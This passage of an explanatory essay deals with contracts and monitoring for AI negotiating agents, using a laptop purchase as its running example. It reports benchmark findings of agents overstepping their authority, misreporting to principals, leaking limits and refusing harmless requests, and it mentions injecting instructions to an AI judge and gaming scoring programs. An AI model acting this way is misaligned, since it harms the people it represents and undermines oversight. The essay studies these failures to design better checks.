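| Llama 1B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 1.331 | never switched | 6.931 | never switched |

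In two other pairings, the more expensive model was predicted to win at every share, and the program learned that too. A second program played the principal. It tried 21 possible shares against a trained agent over 3,000 rounds and ended close to the predicted best share.

These results show that simple learners can find the equilibrium of this model, but they are weaker evidence about real agencies. The researchers set the token prices themselves, mostly so that a threshold would exist, and the program's only aim was the profit in the formula. When three larger language models made the choices, they moved towards the better model as the share rose. But two of them picked it too often below the threshold, and all three bought fewer tokens than would have been profitable.

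The size of the deal matters a lot because c is a cost relative to value. Suppose the cheap model costs $5 to run for the whole laptop purchase and saves $3,000, while the better one costs $105 and saves $8,000. The agency gains from switching if its share of the extra $5,000 exceeds the extra $100 in running costs, so any share above 2 per cent is enough. For a single laptop with the same running costs, the better model would save only an extra $50, so no share could make the switch profitable, and the firm shouldn't want it.

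A flat payment on top of the share changes neither choice, since the agency gets it regardless. If the agency could pay the principal for the job, the principal would do best to charge up front and let the agency keep the whole value. The agency would then pay the full cost of every token and get the full benefit. In the laptop case, it would buy the right to keep every dollar saved below $950, and presumably few agencies would take that risk. If only the principal can pay the agency, the best flat payment is zero.

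### Paying for measured quality

The share contract assumes that the principal knows what the agency pays for tokens. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) drops that assumption. Its motivating example is a healthcare provider that pays by the token for summaries of medical notes. The supplier could send some of the notes to a cheaper model, and the client would attribute any poor summary to the ordinary randomness of language models. The paper proposes scoring each answer automatically and paying according to the score.

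With a pass-or-fail score, the arithmetic is short. Say the better model passes 90 per cent of the time, the cheaper one 60 per cent, and the better one costs at most $3 more per task. If the client pays B for a pass and nothing for a fail, the better model brings in an extra 0.3B on average. That covers the $3 if B is $10. In general,

B = b/(1 − FP − FN),

where b is the largest plausible cost difference, FP is the chance that the cheaper model passes and FN is the chance that the better one fails. FP and FN are the two error rates of a statistical test that tries to tell the models apart. The central result of Saig and colleagues is that this link holds generally. The contract with the lowest maximum payment comes from the test with the lowest sum of errors, and the contract with the lowest expected payment comes from the test with the lowest ratio of false passes to true ones. If the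 agency could use any of several cheaper models, the test has to work against the one that is hardest to distinguish.

A noisy score makes the contract more expensive but still workable. If the pass rates were 80 and 70 per cent, B would rise to $30. A harder task alone doesn't raise the maximum payment, since pass rates of 40 and 10 per cent again give $10. In the experiments, not knowing the supplier's costs made the contracts only slightly worse. For open-ended conversation, scored by another language model, the best scheme that never paid less for a higher score paid nothing for poor work, a standard fee for most work and a bonus for exceptional work.

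This approach also discourages occasional substitution. Each time the agency swaps in the cheaper model at random, it saves at most $3 and loses $3 in expected fees, so it gains nothing by cheating on 5 per cent of tasks. It could still gain by substituting only on easy tasks that both models would pass, but the client loses little there. The greater danger is probably that an agency learns what the scoring program rewards and tunes its agent to that.

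### Detecting a cheaper model

A firm that pays by the token needs another way to check which model it is getting. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested existing methods, including statistical tests on the output, benchmark scores and the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens. They considered suppliers that compress the model, randomly substitute another model or evade benchmarks. They describe detection as difficult for a buyer who can only send inputs and read outputs. They also discuss protected hardware as a way to prove which model ran, though suppliers would have to adopt it.

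*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, reports more success with text alone. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ)/√Σσₜ².

For the token at position t, sₜ is its surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the average surprise that the advertised model would produce there, and σₜ² is the variance. Honest suppliers also change the output, for example by setting a different temperature, which controls how random the text is. Such settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The auditor therefore picks the temperature that centres the scores on zero and counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups.

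The team tried this on two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Each audit used 200 requests and cost less than 16 cents. Across 26 endpoints (points of access to a model) that the team classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. The team then mixed in answers from cheaper models. When these made up 10 per cent of the answers, the audit caught the mixture at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two earlier methods calibrated in the same way caught nothing in the settings where the team compared them.

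The chance that such an audit catches a substitute model depends on how the supplier serves it, which the buyer can't know in advance. This matters to anyone who wants to attach a penalty to the audit. In the setting closest to normal use, the audit caught an older Qwen release 69 per cent of the time when one supplier served it. When the developer's own platform served the same release, the audit never caught it at a 10 per cent substitution rate, even with 400 requests.

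The laptop firm would struggle to use the method itself. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model (the numbers that define it), which developers of closed models don't release. It also needs the prompt behind each answer, and an agency's prompt may include private instructions and the results of earlier searches. The audit would suit the agency better, as a check on its own model supplier. If that supplier is substituting a weaker model, the agency is a victim too, though its client still ends up with a weak negotiator.

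### Tokens, tasks and outcomes

The laptop purchase shows how the fee changes what the agency wants. As above, the better model costs $105 to run and the cheaper one $5, ignoring the agency's other costs. Suppose the agency could charge $150 for tokens whichever model it secretly ran.

| Fee | Agency's income less running costs, better model | The same, cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| $150 for tokens | $45 | $145 |
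| $500 per completed purchase | $395 | $495 |
| 10 per cent of the saving below $950 | $695 | $295 |

Paying by the token encourages padding as well as substitution. An agent that raises its offer by $20 a round needs eight raises to get from $800 to $950. It could instead go up $1 at a time, and the firm would pay for 150 rounds of messages even though the agent broke no limit. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* notes the same incentive to be verbose and to overthink simple problems.

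A fee per completed purchase removes the reason to pad but rewards haste. The agency earns its $500 as soon as a seller agrees, so it profits from an agent that raises its offer from $800 to $950, in breach of the step limit. It also has a reason to close deals it should walk away from, perhaps accepting delivery a week late. The firm could avoid this by paying for each attempted purchase, but then the agency could send each seller one message and report that nobody would deal.

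Of the three fees, only the commission on savings makes it profitable for the agency to use the better model. But the commission depends only on the price. To get a lower one, the agent could accept a shorter warranty, invent a rival offer, or promise the seller next year's order without the authority to do so. It might also hold out for another $10 and miss the deadline. An agency that helps to set the price ceiling will want a high one, to increase its commission. And if laptop prices fell generally, the firm would owe the agency a large commission for no work.

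For this order, a commission based on the price obtained seems the best starting point, payable only if the laptops meet the specification, arrive on time and come with a record showing that the agent kept to the tactic.

### Who signs, and what they can lose

Companies already delegate this kind of work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* mentions law firms that give due diligence to Harvey and software teams that assign bugs to Devin. Agencies can buy access to language models through marketplaces such as OpenRouter, where many independent suppliers offer the same model. Buyers there pick a model by name and don't go through Smith's exchange of announcements and bids.

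A model's name doesn't fully specify the agent that a buyer will get. *API-TAIL* treated 26 endpoints as plain, but identified ten others that served heavily compressed weights, were documented as adding their own instructions, or ignored the temperature that the buyer requested. These practices are not necessarily dishonest, but an agency could keep its promise to supply a particular model and still give the firm an agent that bargains worse than the one in the trial.

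The firm has to establish which company is promising what. If it hires through a marketplace, its contract may be with the marketplace, the agency or both, and a marketplace that only passes on payments may promise nothing about how the agent behaves. The firm wants its contract to make the agency responsible for faithful execution, including any parts of the service the agency buys from others. The agency can then seek matching terms from its model supplier, so that it can recover the loss if the supplier was at fault. Ratings from earlier clients may help the firm choose an agency, but they don't make anyone liable to the firm.

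The terms also need a penalty larger than the loss of the fee. In the contracts of Saig and colleagues, and in the share contract when money can go only to the agency, payment never falls below zero, so at worst the agency works for nothing. In the laptop case, it would lose a commission that the seller could easily afford to replace.

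## Stating the tactic and checking that it was followed

An agency that could lose more than its fee will contest any claim of breach, so the firm needs a tactic that an outsider can check against a record. The laptop tactic is a good start because three of its four instructions are numbers. But it leaves unclear whether "we could probably stretch to $860" is an offer, and whether the agent breaks the $20 limit by offering $840 and then accepting the seller's $870.

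The firm can close many of these gaps by fixing the format of the agent's messages. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, the paper that introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, makes the agent attach one structured action to each message, such as proposing an amount, accepting an offer or asking the principal. A program can then read the prices from the actions and ignore the prose. In one of Liu's examples, a patient named Ethan wants to reduce a $5,450 hospital bill. His agent may agree to $2,650 or less on its own, must ask him about anything up to $3,600, and may never go higher. The firm could add a similar middle band to its own tactic:

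| Clause | Evidence | Can a program decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Open at $800 | First proposal | Yes |
| Raise by at most $20 a round, acceptances included | Differences between successive amounts | Yes |
| Never propose or accept more than $950 | All proposals and acceptances | Yes |
| Ask before accepting more than $920 | Time of the approval and of the acceptance | Yes |
| Order 100 laptops that meet the specification | Order and delivery note | Mostly |
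| Do not reveal the delivery date | Every message to a seller | Only if the agent states the date outright |
| Make no false claim to a seller | Messages, and the facts that the firm supplied | No |
| Act in the firm's interest where the tactic leaves room | The whole record | No |

A program that searches for "14 November" would miss a hint such as "our new starters arrive mid-month". The firm could avoid arguments about hints by banning every remark about timing except one scripted question asking for the seller's earliest delivery date. The agent could then privately compare the answer with the deadline. This rule would make a breach easier to prove, but it would also prevent the agent from trading a later delivery for a lower price.

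### Why the price is poor evidence

The price depends on the seller and the market as well as the agency's conduct, so price alone is not a good way to judge the agency, though it would be easier. A faithful agent may fail to buy anything, and an agent that reveals the deadline may still pay only $880 because some sellers won't take advantage of it.

Suppose the price exceeds $900 in 30 per cent of purchases by a faithful agent and 60 per cent of purchases by an agent that reveals the deadline. If the firm penalised every price above $900, it would penalise 60 per cent of unfaithful executions (its detection rate, *p*) and 30 per cent of faithful ones (its false-alarm rate, *q*). Both rates affect how large the penalty should be. The price can still be a sensible basis for the fee, since a fee doesn't imply a breach.

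### Five duties as events in a log

Liu's tests show how often good results and breaches occur together. They cover 252 situations, including refunds, hospital bills and used goods. Each is run with seven different counterparty tactics, which makes 1,764 scenarios. The counterparty follows fixed rules. For example, if the agent states its principal's limit, the counterparty offers exactly that and won't improve the offer. In 30 per cent of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through. In 10 per cent of the scenarios, the agent should walk away because no acceptable deal exists.

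Liu translated five duties from agency law into events that a program can find in the log, and ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios:

| Duty | Event | Range across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The agent agrees to terms worse than the current limit | 1–26% of episodes |
| Obedience to authority | It accepts an offer or shares a protected document without a required approval | 2–23% |
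| Confidentiality | It reveals the limit (Liu also counts sensitive facts and weaknesses such as a deadline) | 2–80% |
| Candour | It asks the principal to approve an amount that nobody offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | It asks for a supervisor when an institution stonewalls | 7–75% of stonewalling episodes |

Candour and diligence don't count towards faithful success. Faithful success rates ranged from 6 per cent for the weakest models to 75 per cent for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. A simple rule-based program reached 92 per cent, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

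Of the 13,755 agreements that the models reached, 48 per cent involved a breach, and 29 per cent of those were still better for the principal than the limit. Models that closed more deals also tended to have more faithful successes (a rank correlation of 0.90), though even the best model committed a breach in 18 per cent of its agreements. An agency's record of closing deals may therefore help the firm decide whom to hire, but it can't show whether the agent kept to the tactic on a particular purchase.

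In one episode, an agent disputing a broadband bill asked for a credit of $165 and threatened a complaint unless the company agreed to a figure "at or above $145". The customer's secret minimum was $145, and the company paid that amount. The agent had respected the limit but disclosed it. All but one of the models disclosed limits more often than they broke them.

These rates are rough because the program searches for exact values and certain phrases, which misses paraphrases, and because nobody has checked its detectors by hand. Liu ran the models with little or no extended reasoning and included no closed frontier model. Liu also wrote instructions for an AI judge to find false claims to the other side, but left its verdicts out of the results. Candour towards the seller in the laptop purchase is hard to check for the same reason.

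### Why one measure of failure misleads

A penalty for leaks could encourage the agency to supply an agent that says almost nothing. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* measures that risk with PrincipalBench, a set of 75 conversations. One of its two authors works at Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate by phone. The benchmark has six categories, and most have an obvious counterpart in the laptop purchase:

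- **Leakage:** the agent tells the seller that the ceiling is $950.
- **Capitulation:** it abandons a stated position because the seller threatens to walk away.
- **Posture:** it hints that the firm is in a hurry without stating any secret.
- **Authoring:** it keeps the deadline out of the chat but writes it into the purchase request.
- **Moderation:** it exposes a third party's confidence, such as another seller's private quote.
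- **Sanity:** it refuses a harmless request. In the benchmark's example, a baker's agent has to share a sourdough recipe with a colleague.

The researchers tested 13 models on 36 of the items, with three versions of the instructions. Nine models each failed in at most 19.5 per cent of runs, and another failed in 46 per cent. The other three, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54 to 75 per cent, mostly because they refused legitimate requests. Together they did so in 67 per cent of runs and leaked secrets in 3 per cent, compared with 14 and 12 per cent for the nine models that failed least.

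Ranking the models by leaks alone would put the three worst ones first. A firm that penalised only leaks might get an agent that won't tell a seller how many laptops it wants. If the firm penalised only failed purchases, the agency would have a reason to supply an agent that gives in. The contract therefore has to cover both leaks and failed purchases.

A model's leak rate also depends on the test. Qwen3.5-27B was among the models that hardly leaked on PrincipalBench, yet it revealed its principal's limit in 33 per cent of Liu's episodes. The two tests differ in many ways, including how they instruct the model, so the firm should test the agent on the firm's own tactic before relying on either result.

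### Contracts that depend on what the principal sees

A firm can't enforce a clause if it can't observe whether the agent kept it. *Principal-Agent Boolean Games* (Hyland, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, 2023) works out what a contract can achieve under that restriction. Each agent controls some variables that are either true or false, and each choice has a cost. An agent may have a goal of its own, which it ranks above any amount of money. The principal's goal is a logical formula. Under the contract, the principal pays agent i an amount κᵢ(o) ≥ 0, where o is the set of values the principal observes.

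Suppose the agency controls two variables and cares only about money. The variable *b* is true if the price is at most $950, which the firm can see on the invoice. The variable *s* is true if the agent keeps the deadline secret, but the firm never sees the messages. Hard bargaining costs the agency $40, and a filter that keeps the deadline secret costs $5. The firm wants both variables to be true (b ∧ s), and it pays x if the invoice price is at most $950 and y otherwise.

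| What the agency does | What the firm sees | Agency's net income |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps within $950 and keeps the secret | b is true | x − 45 |
| Keeps within $950 and reveals the date | b is true | x − 40 |
| Exceeds $950 and keeps the secret | b is false | y − 5 |
| Exceeds $950 and reveals the date | b is false | y |

Whatever x is, the agency earns $5 more if it leaves out the filter. Raising the fee or adding a penalty for exceeding the ceiling doesn't help, because each changes two rows by the same amount. No contract based on the invoice alone can secure b ∧ s. Hyland and colleagues prove more generally that a contract can make an outcome stable only if no agent has a cheaper option that looks the same to the principal and serves the agent's own goal equally well.

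The obvious remedy is for the firm to keep the messages so that it can observe *s*. It then only has to make the agency's income more than $5 higher when the date stays secret. The firm may also be able to pay someone other than the agency. In one of the paper's examples, the principal can't observe player 2's choice, but player 2 will choose correctly if player 1 acts as the principal wants. Doing so costs player 1 an extra 9, so the principal has to pay more than 9 to change a choice worth only 1 to player 2. Similarly, the firm might pay a marketplace to replace free text with a form for price and quantity. Revealing the date would then take the agency more work than keeping it secret.

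The model assumes perfect observation and agents that calculate correctly. Even so, it is computationally hard to decide whether any contract secures the principal's goal in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. This problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, one level above deciding whether a contract can secure the goal in at least one equilibrium, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete and already hard. But with one agency and the eight clauses above, there are only 256 combinations, so a computer can check them all.

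### When to pay for a closer look

Keeping the messages is cheap, but reviewing them carefully is expensive. Suppose a lawyer charges $100 to read a transcript and always catches any hint the agent gave about the deadline. A free program flags purchases in which the seller stopped conceding unusually early. It flags 20 per cent of purchases by a discreet agent and 50 per cent of those in which the agent revealed the deadline. If the lawyer reads only the flagged transcripts, the average cost of review with a discreet agent falls from $100 to $20 a purchase. But the lawyer now finds only half of the leaks, so the penalty has to double to deter them equally well.

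*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that specify which results of a cheap check lead to a costly inspection, and what the agent earns in each case. The paper tests them on benchmark data for answers from three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer ran past 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with a reference answer. The best contract required inspection only for short answers. It paid $0.47 for a short answer if the human preferred it, and $0.03 for a long answer. This left the user with $1.00 an answer, 14 per cent more than the best non-adaptive contract. These figures assume that a good answer was worth $2, and no real supplier took part.

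The best time to inspect depends on the price. In a second study, on software bugs, the user could run two tests and then decide whether to pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the user bought the extra ones under the best contract if both initial tests passed. At a higher price, the user bought them only if both failed, presumably because the model the user wanted rarely failed both. At a still higher price, the user never bought them.

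The cost of inspection can also cancel out the whole gain from better work. Suppose better work is worth 2 to the principal and costs the agent 1, and the cheap check gives the same result for good and bad work. If an inspection costs 1, the principal pays 1 for the inspection and 1 for the work, and gains nothing overall.

The principal can also inspect at random. In theory, it can always do better by inspecting half as often and doubling the reward after a good inspection, so no best contract exists and the promised payments grow without limit. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues show that a best contract does exist if an inspection can only reduce the agent's pay, as a penalty does. One also exists if the principal can't commit to an inspection rate in advance. This second condition may be realistic, because a firm that expects its threat to work has little reason to pay the lawyer afterwards.

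For any fixed inspection policy, a standard method called linear programming finds the best payments quickly. But the number of policies doubles with each possible result of the cheap check, so ten results give 1,024 policies. Fast methods exist if the agent has only a few options, or if the two checks are independent and the principal wants the agent's most costly option. Otherwise, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A firm whose agency chooses among three or four models should be able to compute its contract.

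### Who decides a disputed case

Some clauses need a judge to decide whether they were followed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI judge that reads the output and the contract's constraints and returns a pass or a fail, and a payment program then acts on the result. The paper adds that independent bodies should provide such judges and protect them from manipulation. Manipulation is possible in the laptop purchase because the seller and the agent both write parts of the transcript, and either could plant an instruction to the judge.

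An AI judge needs to see the whole record of an agent's work. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the faults that left the reply unchanged, but it flagged correct runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Real negotiations are messier than a scripted support desk, so the firm shouldn't expect perfect scores.

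Specific questions help too. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), AI judges with a list of subgoals to check agreed with human raters at a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A list helps less when judging the quality of an argument. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked papers for a Polish legal exam. It had the criteria and the correct analysis, but gave higher marks than the human committee and overlooked many legal weaknesses.

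AI judges also make some odd errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) lists favouring longer records and missing wrong values, such as an order for 10 laptops instead of 100. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even a relatively accurate judge changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two options.

A panel of AI judges is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 for a different panel of ten, and finds that mixing model families doesn't remove the shared errors.

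Human judges disagree as well. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), groups of three legal experts scored simulated mediation cases. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 on the risk of litigation, 0.53 on consensus and only 0.34 on the parties' satisfaction. If the firm and the agency disagree over whether the agent acted "in the firm's interest", the verdict could depend heavily on who hears the case.

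Published agreement figures probably overstate how reliable all of these judges would be in practice, because the parties will tend to settle the clear cases themselves. The AI judges in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* agreed perfectly on 60 conversations chosen for having a clear answer, but their kappa was 0.08 on a small model's output, which had many borderline cases. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates depend on the records it reads, so the firm can't measure *p* and *q* on one agency and assume they hold for another. The firm has to get someone to check a random sample of each agency's transcripts, including those the judge passed.

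The firm could reasonably let a program decide the numerical clauses and have an AI judge search the rest of the record, quoting the message behind each alleged breach. A person should confirm the breach before the agency loses money. For clauses that depend only on judgement, the firm could require two people to reach the same verdict independently. This would penalise fewer faithful agents by mistake but miss more breaches.

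### Evidence to keep for every job

Most of the evidence will come from the agency, which has a reason to leave things out. A common safeguard is a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a code computed from the entry before, so that later changes can be detected. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that this can't reveal an event that never entered the log. It cites an experiment in which researchers made 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

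Proving a breach is easier than proving that none occurred. One authenticated message containing the delivery date is enough to prove a breach. If the agent is accused of acting without permission, the firm also needs a complete record of the permissions it gave. Otherwise, an agent that accepted $940 after a manager approved it by phone would look unfaithful.

The law won't supply these records. As *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act mandates automatic event records only for high-risk systems, and doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection. An agent that buys laptops is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the contract has to require the evidence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both list what such records should contain. Adapted to the laptop purchase, the file would hold:

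- every version of the tactic, with the time it took effect, and every approval or refusal that the firm gave
- every message, proposal and acceptance, and the values that the agent passed to its tools
- a second copy of the messages from a system that the agency doesn't control, such as the firm's mail server or the marketplace
- the versions of the model and software, and the instructions that any further agents received
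- the order, invoice and delivery note, and any payments that the agency received in connection with the deal
- the quotes that other sellers gave at the time, without which nobody can tell whether $940 was a poor price
- each verdict, with the name of the person or model that reached it and the evidence it relied on

This file contains the ceiling and the deadline, so the agency must keep it away from any staff or agents that work for sellers.

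## Setting the size of the penalty

Even with a complete file, the firm will miss some breaches and sometimes accuse an agency whose agent kept to the tactic. The penalty has to be large enough to make up for the missed breaches, and the fee has to compensate a faithful agency for mistaken accusations.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats lawbreaking as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. A larger fine or a higher chance of conviction makes the offence less attractive. The same should hold for an agency tempted to breach, as long as it cares about money and thinks ahead.

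Suppose a seller offers the agency $200 for the firm's delivery date. Write g for that gain and F for the penalty. As before, p is the detection rate and q the false-alarm rate. If the agency sells the date, it expects g − pF. If it keeps the secret, it expects −qF, because the firm may still penalise it by mistake. Keeping the secret is at least as profitable if

(p − q)F ≥ g.

The agency must also be willing to take the job. If C is its costs, including what it could have earned elsewhere, an honest agency accepts only if

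fee ≥ C + qF.

If the firm catches a quarter of leaks and never makes a false accusation, the penalty has to be $800. If it also penalises 2 per cent of faithful executions, the penalty rises to about $870 (200 ÷ 0.23) and the fee has to rise by about $17. If the firm can collect only $500, the gap between the rates at which it penalises leaks and faithful executions must be 0.40, so it has to raise p to 0.42. At these exact figures the agency is indifferent between leaking and executing faithfully, so a careful firm would add a margin.

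The required penalty depends on what the agency gains, which may have little to do with what the firm loses. Public authorities usually start from the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, show that if the authorities catch every offender, a fine equal to the harm leads people to offend only when they gain more than others lose. The firm could also start from its own loss, which it can estimate more easily than a secret payment. If a leak costs the firm $3,000, a penalty of about $13,000 would deter any leak worth less than $3,000 to the agency. But the fee would then have to rise by $261 instead of $17, so the firm can save money by finding out roughly how much the agency could gain from a leak.

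The size of the penalty also depends on whether the agency keeps its gain after the firm catches it. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026) calculates this for a proposed supply-chain system in which companies sign claims about goods and forfeit a deposit if those claims contradict each other. Without false alarms, the deposit must exceed g/p if the cheat keeps the gain, but only (1 − p)g/p if the cheat must return it. With the false alarms in the laptop example, these thresholds become $870 and $652. A clause requiring the agency to hand over any payment from a seller would therefore let the firm reduce the penalty by a quarter. The paper recommends planning for the case in which the cheat keeps the gain, since a fraud is often complete before anyone discovers it.

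### Huge penalties and rare checks

The firm could try to save money on checks by raising the penalty. Becker noted that if offenders are indifferent to risk, only the product of the fine and the chance of conviction affects their behaviour. Catching people is expensive, while a fine just moves money from one party to another, so society would do best to catch very few offenders and give them very large fines.

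The economist James Mirrlees developed the classic version of a similar idea in contract theory. If some outcomes are far more likely when the agent shirks than when it works hard, the principal can punish only those outcomes, very severely, and a diligent agent will almost never suffer. Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, calls such contracts "boiling in oil". He remarks that boiling embezzlers might be good policy if there were no chance of convicting an innocent person.

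False alarms put that condition to the test. If the firm sets the smallest penalty that deters, F = g/(p − q), a faithful agency loses on average

qF = g/(p/q − 1).

F has dropped out, and for a given temptation only the ratio of the two rates matters. Now imagine a reviewer who finds half of all leaks and wrongly reports a leak in 4 per cent of faithful transcripts. The table compares four ways of deterring the $200 leak:

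| Evidence for the penalty | p | q | Penalty needed | Average loss to a faithful agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads half of the transcripts | 0.25 | 0.02 | $870 | $17 |
| The reviewer reads one transcript in twenty | 0.025 | 0.002 | $8,696 | $17 |
| The reviewer reads half, but agencies have learned to hide their leaks | 0.021 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| The firm penalises every price above $900 | 0.60 | 0.30 | $667 | $200 |

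Reading fewer transcripts lowers p and q in the same proportion, so it doesn't raise the average loss to faithful agencies. To that extent, Becker's argument still holds when there are false alarms. It fails when p falls and q does not, as happens when agencies learn to phrase leaks so that the reviewer misses them. The quality of the evidence matters more than the size of F, since the rule based on price needs the smallest penalty of the four but costs a faithful agency more than eleven times as much as reading transcripts does.

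In the third case, the firm pays $4,000 more in fees and recovers the same amount, on average, in wrongful penalties. But the contract would be impractical, because a faithful agency would face a one in fifty chance of losing $200,000 on an order worth less than half that. Many honest agencies would refuse the job or go bankrupt, while the larger fee would not deter an agency that planned to leak.

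Very large penalties make more sense when the evidence is something a faithful agent could hardly produce, such as an authenticated message that states the delivery date outright. *ECO/CPO-DAG* follows this principle. A company automatically forfeits its deposit only if its own signed claims contradict each other, for example if it reports the same goods in two places at once. If a sender and a receiver disagree, people have to decide, because the record doesn't show which of them is lying. The paper accepts that this leaves many real frauds without an automatic penalty.

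A large penalty can also lower the detection rate. Becker suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A manager who would readily confirm an $870 penalty based on a hint about timing might hesitate to confirm one of $200,000.

### When the agency cannot pay

No penalty can take more than the agency has. Polinsky and Shavell build this limit into their model and find that if the harm exceeds an offender's wealth, the best fine takes all of that wealth but still deters too little. The limit also keeps Becker's argument from implying infinite fines. In an earlier paper, *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* (1984), Polinsky and Shavell credit him with showing that the best fine for people indifferent to risk equals their entire wealth.

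If the most that the firm can collect is L, the gap between p and q has to be at least g/L. Most agencies could pay a penalty large enough to outweigh the $200 temptation. But the seller who wanted to keep the price at $950 could afford to give the agency up to $7,200 on top of its lost fee. To outweigh that with p = 0.25 and q = 0.02, the firm would need a penalty of $31,300, about a third of the value of the order, and a small agency may not have that much.

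The alternative is to pay more for good conduct. Rasmusen gives the example of an executive who can work hard, at a personal cost of 10, or do nothing. The company makes a profit of 400 with probability 0.9 if he works hard and 0.5 if he does nothing; otherwise it makes zero. He could get a net 5 elsewhere. To make hard work worthwhile, his pay has to be at least 25 higher after a good result than after a bad one. If the company could fine him, it could create that gap and still leave him with an expected net 5. But he has no money to pay a fine, so the company pays him 25 after a good result and nothing after a bad one. He then expects a net 12.5. The company still prefers this to paying him a flat 5 and having him do nothing, since it expects 337.5 rather than 195.

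The laptop firm faces the same choice between a penalty and a bonus that it withholds if it finds a breach. An $870 bonus gives the agency exactly the same reason to keep the secret as an $870 penalty, because (p − q)F is the same. The total cost to the firm can also be the same. Say the agency needs $600 to cover its costs and a normal profit:

- With a penalty, the firm pays a fee of $617 and can demand $870 if it finds a breach. The agency could end up $252 out of pocket, before counting its costs.
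- With a bonus, the firm could charge the agency $252 at the start and pay it $870 at the end unless it finds a breach. Every possible outcome leaves both sides with the same money as the penalty does.
- If the agency can't pay anything, the firm can only offer the $870 bonus with no charge. A faithful agency then expects about $852, which is $252 more than it needed.

The two are equivalent only if the agency has $252 to lose. If it doesn't, the firm pays that amount on every faithful purchase. In return, the agency will want to keep the client because it earns more than it could elsewhere. A bonus also saves the firm from collecting money from a reluctant agency, but it gives the firm a reason to invent breaches, so a third party should confirm them.

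### Risk and forgiveness

So far we have assumed that the agency cares only about its average payoff. An agency that dislikes risk is easier to deter with a large, rare penalty, but it also wants extra pay for the risk of being penalized by mistake.

To see how much this matters, take an agency that has $10,000 and cares about percentage changes in its wealth, which economists call logarithmic utility. The firm can use the reviewer on half of the transcripts or on one in twenty:

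| | Half of the transcripts | One in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed | $843 | $5,898 |
| Extra fee that a faithful agency demands | $17.60 | $17.81 |
| Average wrongful penalties that the firm collects | $16.86 | $11.80 |
| Net cost of the risk to the firm | $0.74 | $6.01 |

In this case, reading fewer transcripts costs the firm an extra $5 a purchase, far less than it would save if each review cost $100. Risk aversion alone therefore doesn't rule out large, rare penalties. It becomes a serious problem when the penalty approaches everything the agency owns, or when the evidence is so poor that faithful agencies are often penalized.

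Some agencies may prefer risk. Becker cites estimates for seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect on crime than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means the offenders preferred risk. An agency close to bankruptcy might behave the same way, because its creditors would bear most of a large loss. For such an agency, the firm should spend its money on detection.

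Deterrence also fails if the agency expects the firm to forgive it. Rasmusen illustrates this with a car loan. A bank lends 11 to buy a car that is worth 12 to the borrower but only 7 to the bank. The borrower can work and earn 15, less 5 for the effort, or take it easy and earn 8. If the bank always repossesses the car after a default, the borrower works and repays 12, which leaves him with 10, counting the car, instead of 8.

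If the two sides can renegotiate, the borrower shirks and defaults. The bank can repossess a car worth 7 or accept the 8 that the borrower has, so it accepts the 8. The borrower keeps the car and ends up with 12. The bank would lose 3, and it can foresee this, so it never makes the loan. Raising the repayment in the contract would not help, because the borrower would still pay only 8.

Rasmusen traces the problem to punishments that destroy value, as repossession does here. In the laptop purchase, cancelling the order three days before the deadline would also destroy value, and it might hurt the firm more than the agency, so the agency has little reason to believe the threat. A money penalty is more credible because the firm gains what the agency loses.

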